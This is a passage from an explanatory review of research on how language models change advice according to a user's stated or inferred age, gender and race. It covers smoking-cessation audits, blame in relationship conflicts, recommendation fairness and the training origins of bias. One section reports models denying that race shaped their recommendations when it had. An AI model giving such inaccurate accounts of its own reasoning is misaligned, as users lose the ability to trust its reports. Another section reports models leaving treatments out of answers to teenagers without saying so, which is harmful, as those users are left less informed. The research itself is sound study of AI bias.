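| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 78% | 90% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 37% | 65% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 83% | 88% | 88% |
| Grok 4.3 | 55% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Every model named the drugs least often to 16-year-olds. The gap between the lowest and highest age groups ranged from 32 to 67 percentage points, much larger than most of the gaps between women and men.

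Part of the difference is medically relevant. US regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents, and the expert panel that issues national prevention guidance does not recommend them for that age group. The panel withholds a recommendation because there is too little evidence to judge, not because the drugs are known to do harm. A recent trial found that one of them, varenicline, combined with counselling, helped people aged 16 to 25 stop vaping.

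Yousefi and colleagues distinguish between recommending a drug and mentioning it. A chatbot could tell a 16-year-old that prescription drugs exist, that doctors don't usually offer them at that age, and why. If it doesn't mention them, the teenager has less to ask a doctor about. In one answer, Claude Sonnet advised a 16-year-old to talk to a trusted adult or a school nurse and did not name any of the drugs. The scoring counted a drug's name whether the model recommended the drug or warned against it, so it can't show how common each approach was.

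The guidance for minors also can't explain the differences among adults. Advice from Claude Sonnet, GPT-5.5 and Grok changed between 16 and 21, but little after that. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures kept rising, from 37% at 21 to 75% at 68, although the same drugs are suitable for adults at all these ages. Gemini might have been responding to smoking habits instead of age. One of the 21-year-olds had started smoking at parties, while one of the 40-year-olds had smoked a pack a day for 15 years, and a heavy smoker has more reason to consider medication.

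Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat their users as 12 separate scenarios rather than as a test of age alone. One of their four questions was about quitting while pregnant, so a quarter of the answers to the 68-year-olds concern a situation that hardly ever arises at that age.

The models gave teenagers less help in some respects, but about as much basic information as other age groups. Out of seven kinds of information, such as withdrawal symptoms, health risks and telephone quit lines, the average number in an answer differed between age groups by less than one for every model. Claude Sonnet's answers contained an average of 1.4 fewer kinds for self-described experts than for beginners, while the gap between age groups was 0.3.

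Models also differed in whom they most often referred to a doctor or another authority. GPT-5.5 referred teenagers most often, while Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often referred the retired smokers, in 45% and 72% of answers. The Claude Sonnet and Gemini results agree with Weeber and colleagues' finding that a stated older age leads to more referrals, and again conflict with the result from past conversations.

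### Separate rules for under-18s

The smoking audit tested the models through their developer interfaces, without instructions about how to treat minors. In consumer chatbots, companies may also add their own rules. OpenAI, for example, gives extra protections to ChatGPT accounts that its age prediction flags as belonging to minors. Where such rules apply, the difference in treatment is a policy with a known purpose and a stated age limit.

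Such a policy is easier to justify than most differences by age. A person's legal status changes at 18, and some advice that is reasonable for an adult, such as the guidance on smoking drugs, is unsuitable for a child. A 35-year-old who gets unsuitable career advice can correct the model by saying what she wants, but a 14-year-old may not know that an answer was meant for adults. The teenager may also prefer the adult answer, so a company can't rely entirely on the age that users give.

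A fixed age limit treats a mature 17-year-old like a child and an immature 18-year-old like an adult. It also does not determine what each age group should be told. Giving everyone the same medical facts would misinform teenagers when the right treatment for them differs, and removing sensitive facts would repeat the omissions that Yousefi and colleagues criticise. They argue for a minimum set of facts that varies with age when the medical guidance does.

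Predicting age adds a further problem, which is that the system will misjudge some adults. Even a fairly accurate system can do this often, because most users are adults. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that a system correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults:

minors flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

adults flagged: 900 × 0.05 = 45

A third of the flagged accounts would then belong to adults, and ten minors would still have the adult version. If only 50 accounts in 1,000 belonged to minors, about half of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. These rates are invented, but any company that sets its system to catch more minors will also flag more adults.

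Judging by the smoking results, if GPT-5.5 treated a 21-year-old smoker like someone who says he is 16, it would probably not mention a treatment that is suitable for him, and the answer would not indicate that anything had been left out.

Adults misclassified as teenagers can remove ChatGPT's protections by verifying their age. But they first have to notice the mistake, and then provide proof of age that other adults don't have to give. Some adults are probably more likely to face this than others. OpenAI estimates age partly from how long an account has existed and when it is active, so an adult with a new account and a student's routine may be easier to mistake for a teenager than a retired person who has used ChatGPT for years.

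Testing an age-prediction system from outside is harder than running an ordinary audit, because the prediction depends on how someone uses an account over time. A tester can add "I am 16" to a thousand prompts in an afternoon, but a convincing test would need real teenagers and adults of known age to use their own accounts for weeks. It would have to count both the teenagers classified as adults and the adults classified as teenagers, then compare the answers that correctly and incorrectly classified users received to the same questions.

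## Relationship advice and everyday recommendations

Models mostly favour women when people describe a personal conflict, whereas they mostly favour men in advice on pay. They blame men more than women for the same behaviour, and judge people more harshly for how they treat a woman than for how they treat a man. Film and music recommendations also change when users state their gender or age, but usually by about the same amount for each group.

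### The same misconduct by a man or a woman

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 conflicts in which the person asking for advice has clearly behaved badly. In the romantic conflicts, this person controls a partner's money, invades their privacy, uses emotional blackmail, becomes mildly violent or interferes with their career. In the public ones, they might, for example, take credit for a colleague's work or make a false accusation.

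Several models drafted the conflicts with placeholders instead of people, and other models checked the drafts for hints of gender. Experts removed weak cases, and Si and colleagues turned each remaining conflict into two messages. In one example, a beekeeper spends money meant for the bees' winter sugar on a stand and tells the partner who helps run the hives to trust the decision. One version begins "I am a woman" and mentions a boyfriend, and the other begins "I am a man" and mentions a girlfriend. Both ask whether the writer's reaction was reasonable.

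Ten models answered: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and six Chinese models. Gemini 3 Pro scored every answer on six measures. The table shows the averages across the ten models.

| Measure | Romantic conflicts (man / woman) | Public conflicts (man / woman) |
|---|---|---|
| Puts all the blame on the writer | 83% / 60% | 69% / 63% |
| Share of the answer that lectures or accuses | 68% / 53% | 47% / 39% |
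| Share of the answer that sympathises with the writer | 12% / 21% | 17% / 21% |
| Punitive words | 9.4 / 6.1 | 5.5 / 4.3 |
| Understanding or softening words | 2.4 / 3.7 | 2.4 / 3.4 |
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 / 2.7 | 2.4 / 2.4 |

All ten models put full blame on men more often than on women in both kinds of conflict. In the romantic conflicts, the gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Kimi's gap could not have been much larger because the model blamed almost everyone. In the public conflicts, the models treated the behaviour as about equally serious whether a man or a woman had done it, but they still lectured men more.

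Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers, although it was also one of the models being tested. When GPT-5.4 did the scoring instead, 97.5% of the gaps ran in the same direction. Three people who did not know the writers' genders also compared 200 pairs of answers. Their majority view matched the automatic scores 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the measure.

The results give only limited support to the argument that harsher answers about men are justified because a man who uses force is usually more dangerous than a woman who does. The gaps in punitive words and severity were largest in the cases of mild violence, but the gap in full blame was smallest there, at 19 points, compared with 26 points for invasions of privacy, where physical strength hardly matters.

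The gaps narrowed as the misconduct got worse, presumably because serious misconduct is harder to excuse. Using a larger model or one that reasons before answering did not reliably reduce them. In a separate comparison of Qwen models, the larger ones were even harsher toward men.

### Harshness toward men or protection of women

In the romantic conflicts, changing the writer from a woman to a man also changes the mistreated partner from a man to a woman, so the models might be harsh toward men, protective of women, or both. The public conflicts never state the other person's gender but still show a gap in full blame, which suggests that the writer's gender matters by itself. But that gap is only 6 points, compared with 23 in the romantic conflicts.

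Separating the two explanations requires changing each person's gender independently. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11,270 real disputes from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether the poster was in the wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male or female writer and male or female other person. Four models then judged whether the writer was at fault, alone or along with everyone else.

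| Who is writing about whom | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 32B | DeepSeek-R1 (small version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man about a man | 14% | 7% | 20% | 3% |
| A man about a woman | 23% | 11% | 30% | 6% |
| A woman about a man | 13% | 6% | 20% | 2% |
| A woman about a woman | 21% | 10% | 29% | 5% |

GPT-5 mini blamed men writing about women 23% of the time and women writing about men 13% of the time. Changing only the writer from a man to a woman lowers the rate to 21%. Then changing the other person from a woman to a man lowers it to 13%. So about eight of the ten points of difference come from the gender of the other person, whom the model was not asked to judge. The other three models show the same pattern.

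The study's headline figures are changes in odds, which sound more dramatic than the changes in blame rates. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2, while making the writer a woman cut them by 9% to 52%. The largest increase was in GPT-5 mini, yet its blame rate rose only from 14% to 23% when a man was writing. The two measures differ because the odds ratio describes the change within a single dispute, and in most disputes the verdict is so clear that even a large change in the odds won't alter it.

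Verdicts also change by chance. When GPT-5 mini judged the same text five times, only 90% to 93% of its verdicts matched its most common one. The evidence of bias is therefore that the changes favoured one gender more often than the other. For GPT-5 mini, 3,502 changes favoured women and 1,326 favoured men.

Changing a man's girlfriend to a boyfriend also makes the relationship same-sex, which complicates the comparison. In one dispute, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because of the cost. Three of the four models found him blameless when he had a boyfriend but at fault when he had a girlfriend. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 non-romantic disputes. Making the other person a woman still raised the odds of blame in all four models, but only by a factor of about two to four.

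In some disputes, Llama blamed the writer only after the other person was changed from a man to a woman. Reddit readers had blamed the writer in 44% of these disputes, compared with 17% of those where Llama's verdict stayed the same. "Protection" may therefore be too kind a word for this pattern, because in some of these cases Llama's mistake may have been to excuse a writer who had treated a man badly.

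The study doesn't show how much of the gap in GAMA-Bench comes from the partner's gender. It used different models, and those models judged that most of its writers had done nothing wrong, whereas every writer in GAMA-Bench has done something wrong. But its results indicate that harshness toward men doesn't fully explain the gap.

#### Other tests of blame and sympathy

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it was acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, varying only the victim's gender. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.48 for abusing a woman and 7.00 for abusing a man, but 7.00 for torturing either. Since "abuse" brings to mind violence against women more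 than "torture" does, Claude may have been responding to the wording rather than the harm.

Three models' ratings did not vary with the victim's gender or the type of violence. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always strongly disagreed, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always strongly agreed. Protection of women is therefore common but not universal, at least in answers to this question, which people are unlikely to ask when seeking advice.

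Older models also favoured women. *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Levy, Adler et al., 2024) tested 13 models by asking which spouse was right in 29 kinds of disagreement, over issues such as childcare and money. Only first names signalled gender. All 13 models favoured women over people with gender-neutral names, and people with gender-neutral names over men. The scores imply that in disagreements between a woman and a man, GPT-4o sided with the woman about 60% of the time, and text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, about 82%. Because siding with one spouse means siding against the other, this design can't separate sympathy for women from harshness toward men either.

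Non-binary people may get the most favourable judgements. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, had six families of models classify sentences as fair or unfair. The models consistently favoured non-binary subjects and disfavoured male ones.

Models may also fill gaps in a story with assumptions about men, and a dispute described in a few sentences leaves many gaps. Leonardelli et al. (2026), in *Real Men are Tough*, found that models attributed behaviour that fits traditional norms of masculinity to men even when the evidence was ambiguous or missing. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed gender cues.

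*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) had 14 models rate six fictional people and found that swapping everyone's gender barely changed the average rating, from 4.22 to 4.21. This is weak evidence against gender bias because the six were a balanced mix of men and women, so a consistent preference for women would have raised some scores and lowered others by the same amount. The ranking of the six also hardly changed, which is better evidence, though six people is a very small sample.

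### Comparing two lists of recommendations

Blame is easy to compare because a model either assigns it or doesn't. A list of films has no right answer, so researchers usually measure how much it differs from the list the model gives without any information about the user's identity.

*Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method that many later studies use. The researchers asked ChatGPT for 20 titles for "a fan of" a singer or film director, then repeated the request for a female fan, a male fan and so on.

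Suppose a user asks for five thrillers and gets these invented lists:

| Rank | No identity stated | "I am a woman" | "I am a man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heat | Zodiac | Seven |
| 2 | Seven | Gone Girl | Heat |
| 3 | Zodiac | Seven | Zodiac |
| 4 | Sicario | Rebecca | Prisoners |
| 5 | Prisoners | Sicario | Collateral |

The simplest measure is overlap, also called Jaccard similarity, which *Before a Human Reads the Name* used to compare job suggestions. The woman's list and the default list contain seven different titles and share three of them:

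overlap = 3 ÷ (5 + 5 − 3) = 0.43

Overlap ignores order, although people pay most attention to the top of a list. A rank-weighted measure called SERP* gives five points for a shared title in first place, four in second and so on, out of a possible 15. The woman's shared titles are in first, third and fifth place:

rank-weighted overlap = (5 + 3 + 1) ÷ 15 = 0.60

A third measure, PRAG*, compares how the two lists order pairs of titles. A pair passes if its higher title is also in the default list and the other title either ranks lower there or is missing. The five titles in the woman's list make ten pairs, of which five pass, for a score of 0.50. One pair that fails is Zodiac above Seven, because the default list ranks Seven higher.

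The same calculations for the man give 0.67, 0.93 and 0.90, so his list is closer to what the model recommends by default. Zhang and colleagues measure unfairness as the difference in score between the most and least similar groups, which for overlap is 0.67 − 0.43 = 0.24.

This measure can miss obvious stereotyping. If the model gave women five romances and men five war films, and neither list shared a title with the default list, both groups would score zero for similarity, so the measured unfairness would also be zero. The measure also uses the default list as a neutral baseline, although that list may already suit one group better. Without a second default list for comparison, a tester can't tell how much of the difference between lists is random.

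### How much the lists change

Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT with 500 singers and 500 directors. *FairEval* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach with GPT-4o, 1,000 artists and 1,000 directors, and lists of 25 titles. The table shows the difference in overlap between the most and least similar groups.

| Model and lists | Gender | Age | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, music | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
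| ChatGPT, films | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, music | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, films | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The differences by gender and age are mostly small. The largest gender difference was in ChatGPT's film recommendations, where one gender's lists shared about 14 of 20 titles with the default and the other's shared about 13. Stating any gender seems to change the recommendations more than which gender is stated. GPT-4o's film lists for either gender shared only about 16 or 17 of 25 titles with the default, though some of that change may be random.

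Sah and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, but several rows of its film results match Zhang and colleagues' music results for ChatGPT to four decimal places. Two models are very unlikely to produce the same numbers by chance, so those rows are unusable, and the error is a reason for some caution about the rest.

Models can guess gender from viewing history as well as from hobbies and snacks. In *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025), a model inferred that someone who watched romances and family films was probably a woman, and that someone who watched action, adventure and comedy was a man. A model could easily mistake a father who watches Disney films with his daughters for a woman.

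Measures of overlap can't show whether a changed list still suits the user, so *CFaiRLLM* (2024) also checks recommendations against what each person liked. It generally found less unfairness for films than for music, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a larger gender difference for films. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) tests music recommendations with and without the listener's gender, age and country, and its prompts include the artists the person has played and how often. This is a more realistic test than naming one favourite singer, because a good recommender should have little need for gender when it has a long listening history.

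### What models admitted about race

Kantharuban and colleagues (2024) tested whether models disclose using a person's race when recommending universities and neighbourhoods. They sent seven models about 120,000 requests that stated the user's race, implied it through a detail such as a sport or an organisation, suggested it through dialect, or gave no sign of it.

Kantharuban and colleagues used government statistics to measure the share of people in each recommended place who were of the user's race. That share rose when users stated their race, except for White users, and the effect was smaller when users only implied their race. Dialect had little effect on which places the models chose but changed how the models described them. Users with the same transport needs heard more about buses and the subway if they wrote in a dialect associated with Black speakers, and more about bike lanes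 if they wrote in one associated with Hispanic speakers.

The researchers then asked each model, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When users had stated their race, the models nearly always answered yes, except to White users. When users had only implied their race, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time.

Some of the denials were wrong. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet later admitted using race, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were 36.5% Black on average. When it denied using race, they were 17.1% Black, still above the 12.5% it recommended when there was no sign of the user's race. All seven models are now old.

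### What harm each difference does

A stereotyped film list usually does little harm. The user can ignore the titles she dislikes and ask for others, and a bad choice wastes an evening. She may still miss a film she would have loved, and a chatbot with memory could keep narrowing its suggestions for years. Stereotyping matters more when the list contains universities, neighbourhoods or jobs.

Unequal blame can do more damage because it affects someone who is not in the conversation. If a woman controls her boyfriend's money and a chatbot responds to her mainly with sympathy, he may continue to have no access to his money. A man who is blamed too much for an argument may apologise for things he didn't do, or leave a relationship he could have repaired.

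The writers in GAMA-Bench really have behaved badly, however, so a man who is told this plainly may get more useful advice than a woman whose chatbot offers reasons for her behaviour. Leniency toward women, which may partly come from preference tuning, can leave both the women and their partners worse off.

Bias in relationship advice is harder for users to correct than bias in everyday recommendations. A user who is recommended five romances can say that she prefers war films, but one who gets a sympathetic answer about an argument has no obvious reason to question it. The other person in the argument, who is most likely to object, has not seen the conversation.

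## Where the differences come from

A model might advise people differently because of the text it learned from, its later training, or what it infers about a user during a conversation. Researchers have good evidence that models learn stereotypes from text early in training, and that changing a model's internal estimate of a user's gender or age can change its answers. The effects of later training are less consistent. Most of this evidence comes from stories, test sentences and CVs, so it only indirectly explains the gaps in advice on pay, investing or health.

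### Learning from words that appear together

A model learns to predict the next word, so it learns which words tend to appear together. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does in the training text, the model learns to give "she" a higher probability. It learns that "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" in the same way, and nothing in the process separates facts from stereotypes.

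Researchers often measure the association between two words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often the words appear together with how often they would by chance. Suppose that out of a million sentences, 10,000 contain "nurse" and 100,000 contain "she". If the words were unrelated, about 1,000 sentences would contain both. If 4,000 do:

PMI = log₂(4,000 ÷ 1,000) = 2

A PMI of zero means no association, and each extra point means that the words appear together twice as often.

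Researchers found stereotypes in language software well before chatbots became popular. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan reported in *Science* that embeddings learned from ordinary text contained human-like biases. Their method compares how similar the lists are, for example whether women's names are closer than men's to words about family. But a bias in the embeddings may not predict how a system behaves in use.

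Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, traced such associations from training text to a model's writing. They used the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training text is public. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents and counted the female and male words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words, and women were less represented in the text than in the US workforce.

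After the first stage of training, the model's writing closely followed this pattern but slightly exaggerated it. On average, the split between female and male words for an occupation was 25 percentage points from even in the training text and 35 points from even in the model's writing. The researchers discarded any answer that mentioned both genders, which may explain some of the increase.

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied when such associations form. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on pairs of sentences where one fits a stereotype and the other doesn't. In a small OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose fastest in about the first 7% of initial training, while the model was also learning basic language skills. At the very start, the preference was unrelated to PMI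 in the training text. From 2,000 training steps onward, it consistently tended to be stronger where the text contained a stronger association.

This is still a correlation. To show that the text causes the bias, researchers would have to change the text and train the model again. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that other researchers had trained in the same way on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both tests they used, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests.

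Even a change after removing Reddit could be partly or entirely due to chance, because the researchers had only one copy of the model for each mixture of text. When they compared ten copies of another model that differed only in the random numbers used in training, the overall stereotype score on one test varied by about four percentage points, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. The experiment supports the idea that training text affects bias, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to remove that bias.

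### Women shown as younger than men

Online text and images can also teach a model stereotypes that combine gender and age. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) found that women appear younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce.

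The researchers searched Google for images of 3,495 social categories, such as doctor or neighbour, and had people estimate the age and gender of the faces. To check that any age gap between women and men didn't come only from people's perceptions, they also used photographs of celebrities whose ages are public. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in images from the film site IMDb, 5.4 years younger in images from Google and 3.3 years younger in images from Wikipedia. The gap in Google's images tended to be larger for occupations with higher status and pay, though these correlations were weak (about 0.1).

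To measure the same pattern in text, Guilbeault and colleagues examined GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model trained on web pages. The more strongly the model associated a category with men, the more strongly it associated that category with older people (a correlation of 0.87). Eight other language models showed similar patterns. This is indirect evidence about the text, since it comes from associations the models learned rather than from a count of words on web pages.

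An experiment with 459 Americans suggested that these images can affect people's beliefs. Some participants searched Google for pictures of occupations, while a comparison group searched for unrelated things, such as apples. Participants who chose a picture of a woman gave estimates of the average age in that occupation that were 1.75 years lower than the comparison group's, while those who chose a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher. Because participants picked the pictures themselves, their existing beliefs may explain part of the difference.

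#### What ChatGPT did with CVs

In June 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 CVs for people in 54 occupations. They used 16 women's names and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The women in these CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. CVs written without a name described people who were older than the women and younger than the men.

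ChatGPT then rated these CVs, and about 5,000 others written without a supplied name, on a scale of 1 to 100. It gave older applicants higher scores, which may be reasonable because older people usually have more experience. But each year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, or about 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men got the highest scores, while young women scored higher than young men.

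These results weaken the argument that models only reflect accurate averages, because the workforce as a whole doesn't show the age gap that ChatGPT wrote into the CVs. The argument could still hold for some of the 54 occupations, if women in them really are younger than men. The researchers couldn't check this because the census doesn't publish age and gender together for individual occupations, so they compared whole industries instead.

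The CVs also differ from most requests for advice because ChatGPT had to invent everything about the applicant. A woman asking for help with her own CV would normally provide her graduation date and work history. The invented details are more relevant to advice when the user leaves something out, such as how senior she is.

Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern online and in ChatGPT, but did not trace ChatGPT's pattern back to online content. They say the causes remain to be studied. One possible cause they raise is that developers often train models on text from Reddit and Wikipedia, and most Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are men.

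### Before and after tuning

According to Stanford (2025), developers try to reduce stereotypes after the first stage of training, but Guilbeault's team criticises them for relying too much on simple filters. This later training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, followed by preference tuning. Comparing the model before and after each step shows what that step changed.

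For *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four checkpoints of OLMo 3 write 19,200 short stories about workers in 15 occupations. In half of the stories, the model had to choose the worker's gender. The table shows how the odds of choosing a woman changed from those of the first-stage model.

| Checkpoint | Odds of a woman, compared with the first-stage model | Likely range (95%) |
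|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 |
| After preference tuning | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 |
| After training on tasks a program can check | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 |

If the first-stage model wrote about a woman 40% of the time, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise that to about 68%. The final model chose women at a higher rate than their share of the US workforce, except in the most male-dominated occupations.

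Later training added women to the stories but did little to change which jobs the model associated with them. Across the checkpoints, compared with an artist, the odds that a character was a woman were about eight times as high for a secretary and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter.

Most of the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and the ranges in the table overlap so much that the later increases could be due to chance. Preference tuning was therefore probably not the main cause. Some of the first increase may come from a change of prompt, because the first-stage model couldn't follow instructions and needed a different one.

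The words in the fine-tuning examples don't explain the increase either. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men.

Thaler and colleagues found a similar shift in an earlier OLMo model. After supervised fine-tuning, the share of women in the jobs it wrote about was closer to their real share. After preference tuning, it over-represented women in most occupations. The preference data may have contributed, because the answers raters rejected leaned more heavily toward men than the answers they accepted.

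Later training can also create subtler differences. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the first-stage OLMo 3 model wrote slightly more varied stories about women than about men. Each later stage made the stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and not clearly above zero after the two later steps. The final model therefore wrote more varied stories about men. This reversal didn't appear when the model chose the gender itself, so stating the gender seems to matter, as it does in some audits of advice.

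Tuning may make models more biased against transgender and non-binary people, depending on which training steps it includes. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) compared 16 Llama and Pythia models at different stages of training. In most of them, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning increased this bias, while preference tuning alone usually reduced it.

Yahia and colleagues found much smaller changes when they measured which of two sentences a model considered more likely. After later training, the preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen 2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. They also copied internal activity between each model's earlier and later versions, in both directions. The copied activity restored the stereotyped preference about as well as the model's own activity did, so the later training left the underlying associations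 largely intact.

These findings are compatible, because a model can learn to write about more female engineers while still associating "engineer" with men internally. If tuning makes a model more careful with some identity cues but not others, that could also help explain why the direction of a gap in advice depends on the cue. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on advice. Nobody has directly tested whether preference tuning makes models judge men more harshly in relationship conflicts either. That test would require giving the same conflicts to versions of a model from before and after tuning.

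### Whether models are more careful about race

Choukhmane and colleagues found that race labels didn't clearly change investment advice, and suggested that developers may guard against racial bias more closely than gender bias. If so, later training should shrink racial gaps more than gender gaps.

The sentence tests by Yahia and colleagues weakly support this. After later training, the preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly in all three model families, while preferences for other stereotypes changed less consistently. But racial stereotypes were already weaker than gender stereotypes before that training, so part of the difference between race and gender may come from the training text or from the sentences in the test.

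Any extra care seems to apply mainly when race is explicit. *Aligning to What?* (2025) examined covert racial bias, in which a model reacts differently to African American English and standard American English. The bias from the first stage persisted through preference tuning, even when the researchers trained for longer or used different preference data. The amount of bias depended more on which model they started with.

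Kearney and colleagues, who used real past conversations instead of labels, also found differences by race. Both models they tested often gave different answers to Black and White users, as they did to women and men. On some topics, they did so for more than half of the questions. The models also suggested lower salaries to non-White users.

It is therefore plausible that developers have taught models to be careful with statements such as "I am Black", but not that models treat people more equally by race than by gender in general. To test this explanation properly, researchers would need to give a model the same requests for advice before and after tuning, with both explicit and implicit cues for race and gender.

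### What a model infers about the user

Researchers can use probes to find out whether a model has picked up a user's gender or age from a conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, in the following way:

1. They had language models invent thousands of conversations with users of a given age or gender.
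2. They added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation.
3. They recorded the 5,120 numbers inside one layer of the model as it processed the last word.
4. They trained a simple classifier to predict the user's gender from those numbers, then tested it on conversations it had not seen.

The classifier gives each number a weight and converts the total into a probability:

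probability that the user is a woman = S(weight₁ × number₁ + weight₂ × number₂ + ...)

In the layer where they worked best, the probes correctly identified the user's gender in 94% of the test conversations and the age group in 98%. These figures probably overstate how well the probes work on real people, because language models invented the users and may have made them stereotypical. When 19 volunteers used the system, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six messages. Over whole conversations, the estimates were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%).

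#### Changing the estimate

A successful probe shows that information about gender is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. To test that, Chen and colleagues changed the numbers while the model was answering:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

The researchers took the direction from a second set of probes, trained on the model's internal activity just before it answered. Pushing the activity one way made the model treat the user more like a woman, and pushing it the other way more like a man, even though the request stayed the same.

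The researchers asked 30 questions for each attribute, and GPT-4 judged which answer in a pair matched which kind of user. It was right for 93% of the gender questions and all of the age questions, compared with about 50% for guessing. The original probes were slightly better at detecting gender and age but worse at changing the answers. The model therefore relies on somewhat different information when it writes than the information a probe detects most easily.

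Some changes were hard to justify. When the researchers set the user's social class to low, the model stopped suggesting direct flights to Hawaii and said there weren't any. Three volunteers got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One of them, a woman, asked why the model hadn't recommended hiking when she said she was a girl.

This is stronger evidence of a cause than an ordinary audit can provide, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in normal use. The researchers chose questions whose answers might depend on the user, such as how to style hair for a formal event, and altered the activity strongly enough to change the answers. The model is also several years old.

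Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided one weakness of this method by training their probes on plain introductions, such as "I am a 16-year-old", instead of invented conversations full of stereotypes. They could usually push a model back toward the identity a user had stated, even after a conversation that suggested a different one. When users hadn't stated an identity, the researchers tried to keep the model from assuming one. This generally failed, and the models' answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

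In two of the three models, the age probes increasingly classified users as children when they discussed neutral topics and never stated their age. This may reflect how the probes worked rather than what the models had inferred. A convincing test would be to change a model's internal estimate of the user's age and check whether its advice changed too.

### Finding the cause of a gap in advice

An audit of a finished model can show that a cue changes the advice, but not why. For example, Born and colleagues found that models' priorities for women and men closely matched people's ideas about caregivers and breadwinners. The models could have learned this from text about working mothers. Raters could have preferred advice that sounded considerate toward women, or the models could have inferred that a woman probably has children. Each explanation would produce much the same priorities.

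The cause is also unclear when an audit finds no gap. The model may never have learned the stereotype, or later training may have hidden it for the cue the audit used. To tell which, researchers have to change something other than the request.

| What researchers change | What the result can show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The training text | Whether a type of text contributes to the gap | Each version needs new training, and luck can change the result |
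| The checkpoint | When the gap appears or changes direction | Early versions often can't answer questions |
| The internal activity | Whether an estimate of the user affects the advice | A strong push can produce answers the model would not normally give |

Yahia and colleagues found that checkpoints from before the later stages of training often failed to give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, even when given five examples. One solution is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers instead of asking it to write one. Researchers could give every checkpoint the start of a sentence about a woman's or a man's salary request and measure the probability it assigns to different amounts.

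Outsiders can't trace these differences to their source in most popular chatbots, because the companies don't release the checkpoints or the training text. Of the four models that Born and colleagues compared, Llama is the only one whose internal activity other researchers can examine. Claude had the largest salary gap, so Anthropic is best placed to find the cause of that gap.

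## What reduces the differences and whether they affect people

Developers can reduce a gap without knowing where it comes from. Researchers have tried giving models instructions, adding facts, hiding the user's identity, editing models' internal activity and training them further. The clearest successes come from tests in which models made decisions about people, such as whom to interview, so they may not carry over to advice.

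### Telling the model to ignore gender and age

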